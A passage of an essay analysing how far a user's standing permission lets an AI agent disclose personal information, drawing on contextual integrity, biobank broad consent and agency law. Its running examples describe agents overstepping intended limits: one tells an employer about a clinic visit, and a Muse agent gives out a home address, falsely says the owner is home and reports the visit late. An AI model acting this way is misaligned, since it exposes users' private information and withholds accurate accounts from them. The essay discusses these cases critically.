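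The information type also depends on what the recipient can infer. The agent sent a place and a day, but the employer may infer an illness, and if the clinic treats only addiction, he will infer addiction. Nissenbaum (2019) compares the way people derive more revealing data from less revealing data to a food chain, and asks whether the norms for the original data are sufficient for what others infer from it. For a work calendar they often are not, because norms that let colleagues see when someone is busy do not necessarily let them learn why.

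### What a standing permission leaves blank

In giving permission, the user specified a sender and, loosely, a transmission principle, but no recipients. The user limited the data subject and the information type only to what the calendar contained. When the employer's message arrived, the agent treated whoever had written as the recipient and disclosed whatever information answered the question. An agent can do this without considering whether an employer is a suitable recipient for news of a clinic visit.

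The mortgage waiver is also given in advance, but the applicant can tell from it who will send what to whom. Nissenbaum insists on all five parameters because a description that omits some of them is ambiguous. She cites two large studies she did with Kirsten Martin, in which people judged short invented scenarios. The results supported her view that people interpret an incomplete description differently. Someone who lets an agent "send messages on my behalf" may be picturing messages to restaurants, while the developer means messages to anyone who writes to the user.

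Designers can sometimes fix a parameter in advance. Nissenbaum allows that an app for friends might require the subject's consent for every flow, and that a hospital system can rely on the hospital to limit the senders and recipients. A general-purpose agent has no such setting to rely on. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, are particularly concerned that agents will carry information from one context into another. They write that an agent booking a medical appointment may need to give the healthcare provider the user's name and medical history, but should not pass on her financial information. The limit could be stricter, since the receptionist who books the appointment may not need the medical history that the doctor needs.

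When consent doesn't specify a recipient, the information can also go to several. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that gives a user's address to one restaurant while trying to make a reservation. The attempt fails and the agent tries another restaurant, but the first one still has the address.

Matt Robb's "Allow Always" setting was narrower, since it covered one service and an address he had entered for buyers. But sellers usually wait to give out a home address until they have agreed to a visit, and Muse required only that a buyer ask for it.

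### Judging a flow that breaks the norm

In *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum calls a departure from established norms a prima facie violation, meaning that it counts as a violation unless someone can show that the new practice is morally better than the old one. An evaluator compares the two practices by how they affect the interests of the people involved, how well they uphold general moral and political values such as fairness and freedom, and how well they serve the purposes of the context.

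In the clinic case, the employer gets a quick explanation and the user doesn't have to write one. But she loses the chance to keep a medical matter from someone who can affect her pay. This loss is unfair because it falls most heavily on employees who are often ill. The purposes of health care also count against the message. Nissenbaum argues that patients who fear where their information will end up may lie to their doctors, move from one doctor to another or stay away, which can endanger their own health and other people's. A user who discovered that her agent reports clinic visits to her employer might leave them out of her calendar, or she might put off the next one.

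Some new flows pass the test. Suppose the agent sees from the user's phone that she is stuck in traffic, and tells the clinic she will be twenty minutes late. Clinics have not traditionally received reports of patients' movements, so this flow is new. But it helps the clinic see patients on time, and it does her almost no harm if the agent sends only the expected delay and not her location.

Nissenbaum (2007) presents the theory as a way to evaluate transfers of personal information, not as a full definition of privacy, and it does not cover everything that can go wrong with a message. For example, when Muse assured the buyer that Robb was at home, the main wrong was that this was false.

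### The transparency paradox

A company might try to solve the problem of blanks by describing its data flows more fully before the user agrees. *On Notice* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2009) examines this approach, known as notice and consent, in online behavioural advertising, where companies track people's browsing to choose which advertisements to show them. Nissenbaum sets out the main difficulty in her 2011 essay. To inform visitors properly, a website's owner would have to explain what information the site captures, where it sends that information and how others use it. She doubts that more than a handful of experts could piece together the full account, and most website owners are not among them. The account would also soon be out of date, because new firms keep entering the business and signing new contracts.

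Nissenbaum considers it futile to repair notice and consent with shorter notices in the style of nutrition labels, as many critics propose. She calls the problem the transparency paradox. People will not read a notice that describes every information flow, condition and exception, or will not understand it if they do, but a notice short enough to read leaves out the details most likely to affect their decision, such as which business partners receive the information and what those partners have promised to do with it.

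One objection is that patients consent to surgery without understanding all the details, and few people think such consent worthless. Nissenbaum replies that this consent works because patients trust a system of long training, certification, professional codes and oversight by other doctors, developed over centuries, and not because of the form they sign. Online, the individual agreement has to provide all the justification. This is close to Onora O'Neill's view that general consent can only partly justify what large systems do with personal data.

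A full notice of what an agent will disclose would be unreadable, and it is also impossible to write, because the user set up her agent before her employer asked about Tuesday.

But an agent can ask just before it sends something. A question like "Tell your manager you were at the clinic on Tuesday?" takes two seconds to read and omits nothing important. The paradox affects notices that cover many information flows at once, so it doesn't affect a question about a single flow.

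People can approve even short questions by reflex. According to *The Pathologies of Digital Consent*, online consent is most valid when people seldom have to choose, can vividly imagine the harm, and have reason to take the choice seriously. The question about the manager meets the last two conditions, but it meets the first only if the agent has not already asked several other questions that morning.

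### Other people in the inbox

A user can consent only for herself, so a disclosure about a friend needs some other justification. Suppose the user asks her agent to book dinner for four, and one of the guests has mentioned in an email that she is allergic to nuts. Under contextual integrity, the agent may tell the restaurant, because the restaurant needs to know about the allergy to feed the guest safely, and the guest presumably mentioned it so that whoever arranged dinner would take it into account.

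Suppose another friend has told the user by email, in confidence, that his marriage is in trouble. A mutual acquaintance asks why he is not coming to dinner, and the agent finds the email and explains. Nissenbaum uses a similar betrayal, in which a good friend reveals the details of one's troubled marriage, to illustrate how people react when someone breaks a norm of information flow. The user owed it to her friend to keep his secret and could not release the agent from that duty, so her "always allow" does not license the disclosure.

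It is harder to say whether the agent should have read the email at all. The friend wrote to one person, and the company that runs the agent may now hold a copy. Nissenbaum noted in 2011 that third parties may be present online even when we are dealing with people we know. A defender of agents could compare them to secretaries, who have long opened their employers' letters without anyone thinking the correspondents were wronged. The comparison is reasonable if the company uses the email only to serve the user, but much less so if it keeps the email and uses it for advertising, since no secretary had a second employer with an interest in the contents.

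Jenkins and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of thirty experts held in Valencia in March 2026, raise the problem of bystanders without resolving it. An agent may affect people who have never interacted with it, so it is unclear whose consent should govern those effects. Jenkins and colleagues suggest group consent and negotiation protocols for agents that act on behalf of several people. A family might use these for a shared calendar, but a user cannot negotiate with everyone who has ever emailed her. A more practical rule for those people is that the agent must keep any confidence the user would have to keep.

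### Objections to contextual integrity

Nissenbaum concedes that the first step of her theory is "inherently conservative", since it flags any departure from established practice as a problem. She argues that established norms usually represent a compromise between many interests, which deserves some protection against whatever a new technology makes possible. Critics can answer that practices often become established because powerful people like them. If employers in some industry had always demanded a full medical explanation for every absence, and employees had always given one, the agent's message about the clinic would conform to the norm. Nissenbaum could still condemn it, because she requires norms to be legitimate and evaluates them by the same three layers, but the comparison with established norms would not have protected the employee.

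In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, is more worried about future norms. He asks what would happen if judges used the theory to decide lawsuits between individuals and companies that collect data. Practices that survived a court challenge could gradually come to seem normal, and the theory would then offer few ways to reverse them. Agents could change norms in this way without any lawsuit. If enough of them give out addresses on request, buyers will come to expect it and sellers will stop being surprised.

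The natural reply is that a practice must serve the purposes of its context as well as be common. Diamantis doubts that this helps, because the theory gives judges a long list of values, including autonomy, security and efficiency, without ranking them. He also expects the parties to disagree about the context. Nissenbaum compares searching on Google to doing research in a library, but Google could say that its users are consumers of its services. An employer could similarly claim that the message about the clinic belonged to the context of managing attendance, where prompt and honest answers are the norm.

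That claim would not justify the message, since employees ordinarily give their own explanations even when the subject is attendance. The objection is stronger in Robb's case. Facebook advises sellers to meet buyers in public, yet his Marketplace profile held a pickup address, so Robb and Meta could each cite an established practice. The theory identifies their disagreement as one about the condition for releasing the address, but does not by itself settle it. Diamantis does not argue that any rival theory would do better, and says the others may be worse.

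A different objection is that agents are too new to have well-defined norms. According to Jenkins and colleagues, some of the experts in Valencia would discard contextual integrity for that reason, while others think the basic idea is sound and only its application must change. Nissenbaum answered a similar argument about the internet in 2011. She denied that the internet is a context, because people use it to bank, worship and look for work, and each activity has its own norms. By the same reasoning, an agent is not a context either. The clinic case required only familiar norms about employees and their health, and none about agents.

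Some information flows have no familiar counterpart, such as those between two agents that negotiate on behalf of strangers. In her 2019 article, Nissenbaum says that an evaluator can then describe the flow by its five parameters and go straight to considering interests, values and purposes. This is sound advice for an evaluator who has time to deliberate, but it is less useful to a developer whose agent must reply within seconds, or to researchers who use the theory to test agents and need to know the right answer before they can mark a disclosure wrong.

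The last objection is that competent adults may share their information however they like, even if hardly anyone else would. Imagine a user with diabetes who is tired of being discreet and tells her agent, "If anyone at work asks where I was, tell them, clinic included." Her employer asks, and the agent tells him. This does not violate contextual integrity, because the norm leaves the decision to the employee and she has made it. Established norms matter much less when a user has given a clear instruction about her own information than when she has said little. When she has said little, the norms are part of the evidence about what her permission covers. For example, "send messages on my behalf" most naturally means the sort of messages that people in her position send.

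The conflict is real where a norm does not leave the decision to the individual, as with the secret ballot. Nissenbaum answers that privacy norms sustain social institutions as well as protect individuals. Suppose job applicants could have their agents send employers their complete medical records. Healthy applicants would have a reason to, and employers might then draw conclusions about everyone who did not. This is a good argument for forbidding employers to accept the records, but a weaker argument that the agent violated the privacy of a healthy applicant who wanted the job and told it to send hers.

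## Broad consent in medical research

Biobanks store samples, such as blood or tissue, and data about the people who gave them, for later studies. They usually ask for broad consent, which is permission for studies that nobody has designed yet. Most ethicists who accept broad consent do so because of the safeguards that come with it. A company that defends an AI agent's general permission by comparing it to a biobank's therefore needs to show that the agent has similar safeguards.

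### Why biobanks cannot name their future studies

Researchers have regularly stored and used human tissue for more than eighty years. As Hoeyer recounts in *The Ethics of Research Biobanking*, people began to treat this as an ethical problem only in the 1990s, when genetic research, patients' rights and commercial interest were all growing.

The norm in research on people was then specific consent to each study. This suits a study that is already planned. Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues (2019), in *Broad consent for biobanks is best*, give the example of research on how treadmill exercise affects muscle. The researcher knows what she will do to the volunteers, so she can warn them that they may injure themselves or get an infection from a biopsy.

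A biobank collects the samples first, and researchers design most of the studies later. Mikkelsen and colleagues point out that researchers may use the material in dozens or hundreds of new projects a year for decades, and that nobody had thought of most of these projects when the donors enrolled. One study of the kind biobanks make possible looked at whether taking folic acid supplements in pregnancy was linked to autism in the children.

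If a biobank went back to every donor for consent before each project, some might stop reading the constant requests or agree out of habit. Others will have moved or died, and if enough people fail to reply, those who remain may no longer represent the original group.

Many biobanks therefore ask donors for consent only once. In *Data in question*, a 2019 survey of people who work in European biobanks, 59.7% of respondents said their biobank's consent let researchers use material in many projects without asking again. Another 24.2% said it covered only the study the donor had joined.

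The term "broad consent" covers a wide range of practices. Wiertz and Boldt (2022), in *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments*, find no agreed line between broad consent and "general consent", which does not restrict research aims and is much the same as blanket consent. According to *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* (2025), the limits set by a consent form may include a ban on commercial use or on genetic studies.

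### What the rules require

The Common Rule, the main set of US rules for research on people, applies to research that federal agencies conduct or support. A revision that took effect in 2018 made broad consent a legal category and specified what it must include. HHS, the US health department, has noted that institutions had by then used broad consent forms for many years.

Researchers may use broad consent only to store and reuse identifiable information or samples collected for another purpose. *Understanding Broad Consent* (Maloy and Bass, 2020) gives the example of an investigator who wants to test an asthma drug on children. The investigator cannot rely on broad consent because the trial involves giving the children a drug, not just reusing their information or samples.

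The table lists what researchers must tell a donor under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), and how far each item limits the permission.

| What researchers must tell the donor | Effect on the permission |
|---|---|
| The types of research, in enough detail that a reasonable person would expect the consent to permit the studies actually done | Excludes studies of an unexpected type |
| Which information or samples they might use, whether they might share them, and what types of institutions or researchers might do the research | Limits the material and the recipients |
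| How long they may store and use the material | Sets an end date, unless the period is indefinite, which the rule allows |
| That they will not give her details of specific studies (unless they plan to), and that she might have refused some of them | Sets no limit, but tells her what she is giving up |
| That they may not pass on medically relevant results (unless they always will) | Sets no limit, but corrects a likely expectation |
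| The foreseeable risks and benefits, and how far they will keep her records confidential | Limits who may learn her identity, as far as the promise goes |
| That she may refuse, or stop taking part, without penalty | Lets her end the permission |
| Where relevant, that the research may make a profit or sequence her whole genome | Identifies two uses she might object to |
| Whom to contact with questions or after a harm | Gives her a way to check and complain |

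The warning that the donor might have refused some of the studies is unusually frank, because it makes clear that by signing she gives up the chance to object to each one. A user who waives the right to be asked before an AI agent discloses something needs the same warning.

An institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews research on people, may not omit or alter any of these items. Under HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a study that relies on broad consent can avoid full review only if an IRB determines, among other things, that the consent covers the study. An IRB has at least five members, including one whose main concerns are nonscientific and one with no other tie to the institution. Members may not review projects in which they have a conflict of interest.

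The rule also bars an IRB from waiving consent for the use of a person's identifiable material once that person has refused a request for broad consent. Without such a refusal, an IRB can ordinarily waive consent for low-risk research that would otherwise be impracticable.

According to its *Broad Consent* page, the University of Oregon does not plan to adopt broad consent, because it requires a sophisticated tracking system and researchers have alternatives.

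In US law, de-identification is mostly a substitute for broad consent rather than a condition of it. A researcher needs no consent for secondary research if she records the information so that nobody can readily tell whose it is, and if she does not contact or re-identify the donors.

The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), whose guidelines ethics committees in many countries use, puts more weight on the institution that keeps the material. Its 2016 revision merged the general guidelines with a separate set that covered biobanks, according to *Revised CIOMS International Ethical Guidelines* (2016), a summary in the medical journal *JAMA*. BBMRI-ERIC (2016), a European network of biobanks, reprinted a passage from *JAMA* stating that broad consent "in essence is consent for governance". Good governance is supposed to make up for the control the donor loses.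 The governance system should specify which legal entity holds the material, how the biobank obtains the donor's authorization, and how it decides whether to tell donors about unexpected findings.

Under the CIOMS guidelines, a biobank should also explain its purpose, its rules of access and the foreseeable uses, including commercial ones. For tissue left over from medical treatment, the guidelines allow an informed opt-out instead, in which the hospital keeps the tissue for research unless the patient objects. Mahaisavariya (2018), in *Collection, storage and use of biological materials and related data*, lists the conditions for treating a patient's silence as permission, including that the patient knows the procedure exists and has received sufficient information.

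Miranda Montoya, Bravo Chamorro and colleagues (2022), in *A blank check or a global public good?*, interviewed 24 ethics committee members in Colombia, which had no national guidance on broad consent. Most were uneasy about consent forms that did not specify who would use the data or why, and suggested that describing in advance how the data would be governed would ease some of their concerns.

Consent forms do not always meet these standards. Anek, Dukaew and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of compliance and language use in broad informed consent forms*, checked 54 forms from international clinical trials with a site in Chiang Mai, Thailand. In 35 of them, there was no clear statement that donors would not be told about later studies. On average, 0.6% of a form's text covered this point. Nine forms did not specify any type of future research, which brings them close to blanket consent.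 The Common Rule may not have applied to all of these trials. However, an ethics committee had approved all 54 forms, so approval by an independent committee does not guarantee that donors learn what broad consent means.

### Consenting to a system of governance

Mark Sheehan, an ethicist at Oxford, thinks critics of broad consent often start from the mistaken assumption that only specific consent can be valid and fully informed. Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues (2019) call this the "fallacy of specific consent" in *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research*.

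Their counterexample is a person who asks a friend to order for her in a restaurant. She doesn't know what she will eat, but she has made a genuine choice. To make that choice well, she needs to know how her friend will choose and what he will be trying to achieve, but she doesn't need to read the menu.

On this view, a donor agrees to let a governance body decide which studies go ahead, in line with a stated purpose. She can be well informed about that body, even though she does not consent to the folic acid study or any other particular study. This also partly answers Onora O'Neill's point that people consent to acts under a description, since the donor has accepted the description "whatever this committee approves". Members of the public may find this reasonable. In *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs* (2026), they judged broad information enough for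 valid consent to donating eggs for research, although specific information scored higher.

The restaurant example makes delegation look safer than it often is. The friend who orders probably knows what the diner likes, and the diner will see the dish before she eats it. But a biobank's committee has never met most donors, and a donor may never hear of the study that used her blood.

Sheehan and colleagues also discuss who should decide how many choices donors get, in response to proposals for dynamic consent, which lets donors manage their choices on an online platform. They think research is more like a flight, where passengers choose whether to fly but cannot redirect the plane once it is taxiing, than a sandwich shop, where customers can choose every topping. Research, they argue, is a technical, collective project for the benefit of future patients, and donors who change their preferences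 midway can make the results less reliable. They conclude that researchers and governance bodies should design the offer, and people should decide whether to accept it.

A personal agent is more like the sandwich shop. It exists to do what its user wants, no future patient suffers if she insists on approving messages about her health, and she knows better than the developer what her employer should hear. Sheehan and colleagues' reasons for offering donors fewer choices are therefore reasons to offer an agent's user more choices.

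Mikkelsen and colleagues argue that broad consent can inform donors better than specific consent does. Once a donor has given a sample, further studies of it pose almost no physical risk to her. The main risk is that someone will leak or steal her information, and that risk depends much more on the biobank's security and sharing policies than on the topic of any one study. A biobank can explain these policies face to face at enrolment because it has to do so only once.

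They concede that this does not protect a donor's values. Suppose a woman agrees to cancer research, assuming it will never involve cloning human tissue. Years later, cloning becomes a standard technique in the field, and the biobank, which never recorded her assumption, sends out her sample.

Mikkelsen and colleagues conclude that broad consent is best, provided it is also "deep", which requires two additions. First, a review must determine whether each new study falls within what donors agreed to, separately from whether it is otherwise ethical. Second, the biobank must report to donors regularly, perhaps once a year, on what it has done and what it plans to do. Without these reports, donors might forget that they are in the biobank and so be unable to use their right to leave it. The consent form would say that the consent is valid only if the biobank sends the reports.

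Even then, a committee can misjudge a borderline study, and some donors will contribute to research they would have refused. Mikkelsen and colleagues accept this risk because only specific consent protects better against it, and specific consent has worse problems.

### Objections about information and control

Bjørn Hofmann, a Norwegian philosopher of medicine, is a critic of broad consent. His *Broadening consent—and diluting ethics?* lists the usual arguments for it, such as that the research has large benefits and low risks and that asking for consent respects people's autonomy. Mikkelsen and colleagues report the critics' objection that consent is informed only if the donor knows how researchers may use her sample, and that nobody knows this at enrolment.

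Sheehan can answer that the donor consents to the system and is informed about it. This answer works if she can judge the system, but a person reading a seven-page form in a hospital can hardly tell a careful committee from a careless one. She has to trust other people to have set up the system well. Much of the justification must then come from something other than her consent, as O'Neill argued about large systems.

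Timothy Caulfield, a Canadian health law scholar, is more concerned about control. Wiertz and Boldt cite him and Jane Kaye for the view that specific consent respects self-determination because participants know what they are agreeing to and can take an informed position on it. Under broad consent, a committee takes that position for them.

Wiertz and Boldt make a related criticism of Mikkelsen and colleagues. They say the argument about risk treats self-determination as valuable only because it helps people avoid harm. People may also want to decide which purposes they support. A pacifist could object to military research on her cells even if nobody learned they were hers.

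Defenders of broad consent can reply that giving donors more control can hold back research. Sheehan and colleagues count unused data as a harm, because patients go without treatments that research might have found. They also deny that researchers must maximize donors' autonomy regardless of the consequences. This reply is strong when the loss of control is small and the public benefit is large, as when a donor's blood is one of the 500,000 samples that UK Biobank set out to collect. It is much weaker for the agent's message about the clinic visit, which brings no comparable public benefit.

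Wiertz and Boldt conclude that no model of consent meets every ethical concern, and that the right balance depends partly on the surrounding institutions, including data protection and laws against discrimination. A donor can reasonably sign a broader form if her insurer cannot use the results against her.

### The Havasupai samples and the Texas bloodspots

The Havasupai are a small tribe who live in the Grand Canyon and have a high rate of diabetes. Starting in 1990, researchers from Arizona State University collected blood from members of the tribe, many of whom understood that it was for research on diabetes. The consent form was broader and referred to studying the causes of "behavioral/medical disorders". Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the migrations of the tribe's distant ancestors.

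Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, found out in 2003 when she attended a doctoral student's presentation at the university. The tribe and some of its members sued. A trial court dismissed the claims on procedural grounds, and an appeals court revived them in *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008). In 2010 the university's governing board settled, paid $700,000 to 41 members and returned the remaining blood. Therese Markow, the geneticist who had led the research, maintained that the donors had consented to more than diabetes research, but no court decided whether they had.

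The form's wording covered research on schizophrenia, which is a behavioral and medical disorder, but even on a generous reading it did not cover research on an ancient migration, because a migration is not a disorder.

But the way the researchers presented the project was also evidence of what the donors meant. If they presented it as a response to the tribe's diabetes, they had good reason to think that donors were agreeing to diabetes research. Under Tom Dougherty's due diligence principle, they should then have checked with the donors before studying a condition as stigmatized as schizophrenia. This was practicable, since the tribe had only several hundred people. Robb's case is similar because he agreed to a setting that covered much more than the one purpose he had in mind.

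The harm also did not depend on anyone being named. A finding about schizophrenia or inbreeding among the Havasupai affects how outsiders see every member, including those who gave no blood. The research on migration contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. Even very specific consent from each donor could not have covered the members who gave no blood.

Texas hospitals prick newborns' heels to test for rare diseases. From 2002, the state kept the leftover dried blood indefinitely and made some of it available for research without asking parents for consent. Five parents sued in 2009, and in the settlement the state agreed to destroy more than five million samples. Removing a baby's name from a sample protects the baby's privacy, but it does not address parents' objection that nobody asked them.

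### When researchers must ask again

Some defenders of broad consent say that donors consent to a framework, which includes the biobank's aims, its conditions for acceptable use, its governance and how these affect donors. On this view, an unforeseen study within the framework needs no new consent, but a fundamental change to the framework does.

Three developments test this criterion. Sequencing a donor's whole genome can reveal far more about her and her relatives than testing a single gene. Sharing data with other institutions may put it under rules that the donor never saw. Commercial use changes who benefits. Whether any of these is a fundamental change depends on what the biobank originally promised, so the criterion is almost useless if the promise was vague. The researchers who used the Havasupai samples moved from studying the causes of disease to studying the history of a people.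 This changed the aim of the research, so by this criterion they needed new consent.

Sheehan and colleagues similarly reserve new consent for special circumstances, such as a change in policy or in how researchers get access to the data. *Respecting Autonomy Over Time* (2015) called official guidance on when to seek new consent vague. It reported that the US research protection office had suggested researchers may need to repeat or supplement consent when the study design or the risks change, or when a substantial period has passed.

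In practice, whether donors are asked for new consent depends on people who have reasons not to ask. *From consent to participatory governance* (2026) reports interviews with researchers and others involved with cell lines grown from patients' donated cells. Several thought that new technology, or exchange with a company not covered by the original consent, could require new consent, but none knew of a standard procedure for obtaining it. Some worried that donors might withdraw if contacted. That worry is understandable, but it is also a reason for someone else to decide whether to contact them.

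Maloy and Bass describe what a US researcher can do when the original consent is too narrow. If there are few donors, she can ask them for new consent. If there are many and the study is important, she can request a waiver from the IRB, an outside committee that decides whether the study may go ahead without the missing consent.

### Comparing a biobank's safeguards with an agent's

According to *Participatory Disease Surveillance Systems*, ethicists accept broad consent only if a committee or another competent body approves every new study and participants can withdraw at any time. The Common Rule also requires stated limits, and researchers often remove identifiers. The case of the agent that told its user's employer about her clinic appointment tests whether these safeguards transfer to AI agents, because the message identified her to someone she knows.

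**Independent review.** A system like Muse's Sentinel can give an agent a rough counterpart to IRB review. Sentinel checks each proposed action, while an IRB reviews a study and not each use of each sample. But Meta built both Muse and Sentinel, whereas an IRB must include an outsider and exclude members with a conflicting interest. And if the user agreed only to let the agent "send messages", even an impartial reviewer would have no stated limit to check the message to her employer against.

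The limits stated in broad consent transfer easily to AI agents. A user could permit disclosures to restaurants and delivery companies but not employers, allow the agent to share names and times but not health information, and set the permission to expire after a month. Muse already allows some limits of this kind. The Common Rule's test, whether a reasonable person would expect the consent to permit this type of use, would be a sensible addition. A reasonable user who connects her calendar so that an agent can make bookings would not expect the agent to explain her absences.

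**De-identification** has no counterpart here. A diabetes researcher usually doesn't need to know whose blood is being used, but the employer asked about one particular employee. Even without her name, the message would have come from her account in reply to a question about her. The agent could have protected her by writing "a personal matter" instead of mentioning the clinic, but that would have reduced the information disclosed rather than hidden whose it was.

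De-identification is imperfect even in research. The Congressional Research Service's *Updated Common Rule* notes that people can re-identify supposedly anonymous genomic data by matching it with other data, and HHS requires agencies to re-examine what counts as identifiable at least every four years. But re-identification takes effort, and a researcher who relies on the exemption for de-identified data is not allowed to attempt it. The employer, by contrast, knew who she was before he opened the message and had made no promise about what he would do with the answer.

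This also undermines the argument that one general explanation can cover the main risk. A donor's risk depends mostly on how well the biobank protects its data, whichever study comes next, but the risk to an agent's user changes with each message. The same secure system can give her name to a restaurant and her medical history to her manager, and she could not have learned which to expect from a description of Meta's security.

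**Withdrawal.** A user can disconnect her agent as easily as a donor can leave a biobank, and probably more easily, but withdrawing protects her less. Norway's Janus Serum Bank destroys the samples and deletes the data of donors who withdraw, according to the consent statement in *Prediagnostic Serum Immune Marker Levels and Multiple Myeloma*. It also lists current projects on the web, so a donor may learn about a study she dislikes while it is still running. Withdrawal cannot undo a completed study, but it can prevent many possible future uses of a stored sample. Disconnecting the agent does not retract the message the employer has already read.

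## How the law reads general permissions

A biobank's committee can judge a study that the donor never heard of, but most people who act for others have no committee to consult. An assistant, broker or lawyer often starts with a short instruction and has to work out what it permits. In law, this person is an agent and whoever gives the instruction is the principal. The law of agency, which governs what an agent may do, developed around human beings.

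### What a human agent may infer

Agency law scholars DeMott and Tan (2025) describe agency as a consensual relationship that is always fiduciary, meaning the agent owes the principal loyalty. The standard summary of the US rules is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), which courts often follow although it is not a statute. Under its definition, an agent has actual authority to do something if she "reasonably believes, in accordance with the principal's manifestations", that the principal wants her to do it. Manifestations include conduct as well as words. The belief must be reasonable when the agent acts, not just when the principal gives the instruction.

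An instruction rarely mentions every step. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces the Restatement's rule that an agent's authority also covers unstated acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". A driver told to take a package across the country may buy fuel at the principal's expense, but he has no authority to sell a house.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives a harder example. At 3 p.m. a manager tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although the postal service would have charged $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority, given the urgency and the lack of direction. A principal who grants wide discretion may regret it, but has to accept the agent's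 reasonable choices.

If the agent knows what the principal meant by an ambiguous instruction, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the instruction means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take it to mean, given the context and the agent's duty of loyalty. The limits of the permission depend on the available evidence, as they do in Tom Dougherty's account of consent.

Suppose a human assistant had the permissions in the two invented cases. He could give a restaurant the user's name, because the booking required a name. But when her employer asked about Tuesday, he could not reasonably believe she wanted him to mention the clinic, since a vaguer answer would have been enough.

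Matt Robb's case would be closer. An assistant told to sell the keyboard and given a pickup address could reasonably believe that Robb wanted some buyer to have the address, but she would also know that nobody had told him about this buyer. Kolt (2026) notes that an agent must sometimes ask the principal for clarification, although asking takes effort and reduces the benefit of delegating. Here, asking would have taken only one message.

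The Restatement also requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that she knows the principal would want to have. An assistant who arranged a visit and reported it only late that night, as Muse did, would probably have breached this duty even if she had authority to arrange the visit and give out the address.

A standing permission can also lapse without anyone revoking it. Under the Restatement, actual authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If a user's messages show that a former partner has started following her, a human assistant could no longer rely on her having once said "always" to keep giving out her address.

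The buyer, however, might have been able to hold Robb to a sale he never approved. The doctrine of apparent authority can bind a principal to a deal if the principal's words or conduct led the other party reasonably to believe that the agent had permission. This doctrine protects people who deal with agents, but it does not excuse an agent who exceeded her instructions.

### Describing a permission more generally than the principal did

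An agent who wants to justify an act can usually describe her job generally enough to include it. "She let me handle her calendar" and "she let me deal with her employer" both cover the message about the clinic. US courts have faced this argument in disputes over care homes, where a relative signs both the admission papers and an agreement to send future claims to private arbitration instead of court.

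The Arkansas Court of Appeals (2024) refused to let a party prove authority by describing the relative's role "at a greater level of abstraction". It observed that most state courts to consider the question have held that authority over health care does not include signing a separate, optional arbitration agreement. An Arizona court reached the same result in 2021. Gust Rosenfeld's *Arizona Court of Appeals Rules that a Health Care Power of Attorney* (2021) reports that the patient's document let her representative make medical decisions and assert certain claims, but did not grant "wholesale authority to take any legal action".

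The result changes when the extra term is part of the task. The Arkansas court distinguished an earlier case in which a resident had told her mother to "complete the admission paperwork on her behalf". The home would not admit the resident without the arbitration term, so her permission covered it. Similarly, in *Dye v. Tamko* (2018), a federal appeals court held homeowners to terms printed on packages of shingles that their roofers had ordered and opened. The court cited the Restatement's comment on necessary and incidental acts, according to the American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018).

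These decisions concern contracts, so they apply to disclosures only by analogy. Giving the restaurant a name is like the compulsory term, because the agent can't book a table without it. Mentioning the clinic visit is like the optional agreement, because the agent could have explained the absence without it. Giving out Robb's home address again falls between the two.

### Confidential information and disloyalty

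The Restatement also forbids an agent to use or communicate the principal's confidential information for the agent's own purposes or those of a third party. An assistant who mentions the clinic because he thinks it will protect the user from blame exceeds his authority, but he does not breach this duty, because he is trying to serve her. If he mentions it to please her employer, he also breaches the duty of confidentiality. So does an assistant who reads her letters to sell her things. Kolt's examples for AI agents involve breaches of this duty, such as using a user's confidential information to create personalized marketing or to train new models.

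Under the Restatement, a principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal only if the agent acts in good faith, deals fairly and reveals all material facts, except those she has indicated she already knows or does not wish to know. The consent must also concern either a specific act or acts "of a specified type that could reasonably be expected" in the ordinary course of the relationship. A principal may therefore waive some of the information, but she cannot validly give blanket consent to disloyal acts.

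In *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott 2015), Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains why the law treats the two kinds of permission differently. She calls the consent behind ordinary authority "lurking" consent. The principal gives it once, and it remains in the background, binding her to later transactions, even those she would by then prefer to avoid. Consent to disloyalty is more like consent to what would otherwise be an injury. It covers particular conduct and does not extend to conduct of a different kind, just as someone who agrees to a fist fight has not agreed to have a finger bitten off.

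She adds that an agent can't escape liability for disloyalty by proving that the principal, or any reasonable principal, would have agreed if asked. If the law accepted this excuse, agents might act first and hope that things turned out well.

Courts sometimes infer consent from a well-known practice. In one case DeMott discusses, a photographer who specialized in babies complained that her stock agency also accepted baby pictures from her competitors. The court held that she had impliedly consented, because a stock agency exists to offer customers a choice of images. A company could use the same argument if its customers knew how AI agents handled their information. The argument is weak in a product's first months, when there is hardly any practice for customers to know about.

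### Lawyers' disclosures and advance waivers

Lawyers are agents with an especially strict duty of confidentiality. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which nearly every US state has adopted in some form, protect all information relating to the representation of a client, not just secrets. Apart from a few exceptions, such as preventing a death, a lawyer may reveal this information only with the client's informed consent or with implied authority to reveal it to carry out the representation. According to a comment on the rule, this implied authority may cover admitting a fact that nobody can properly dispute. The client can narrow the implied authority by instruction.

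A client's general permission lets a lawyer disclose information only for the purpose for which it was given. A lawyer pursuing a client's claim for a back injury can send the insurer the injury records without asking about each page, because the claim depends on them. But if the client's employer calls to ask where the client was on Tuesday, she cannot say he was at a clinic, because answering does not help the claim.

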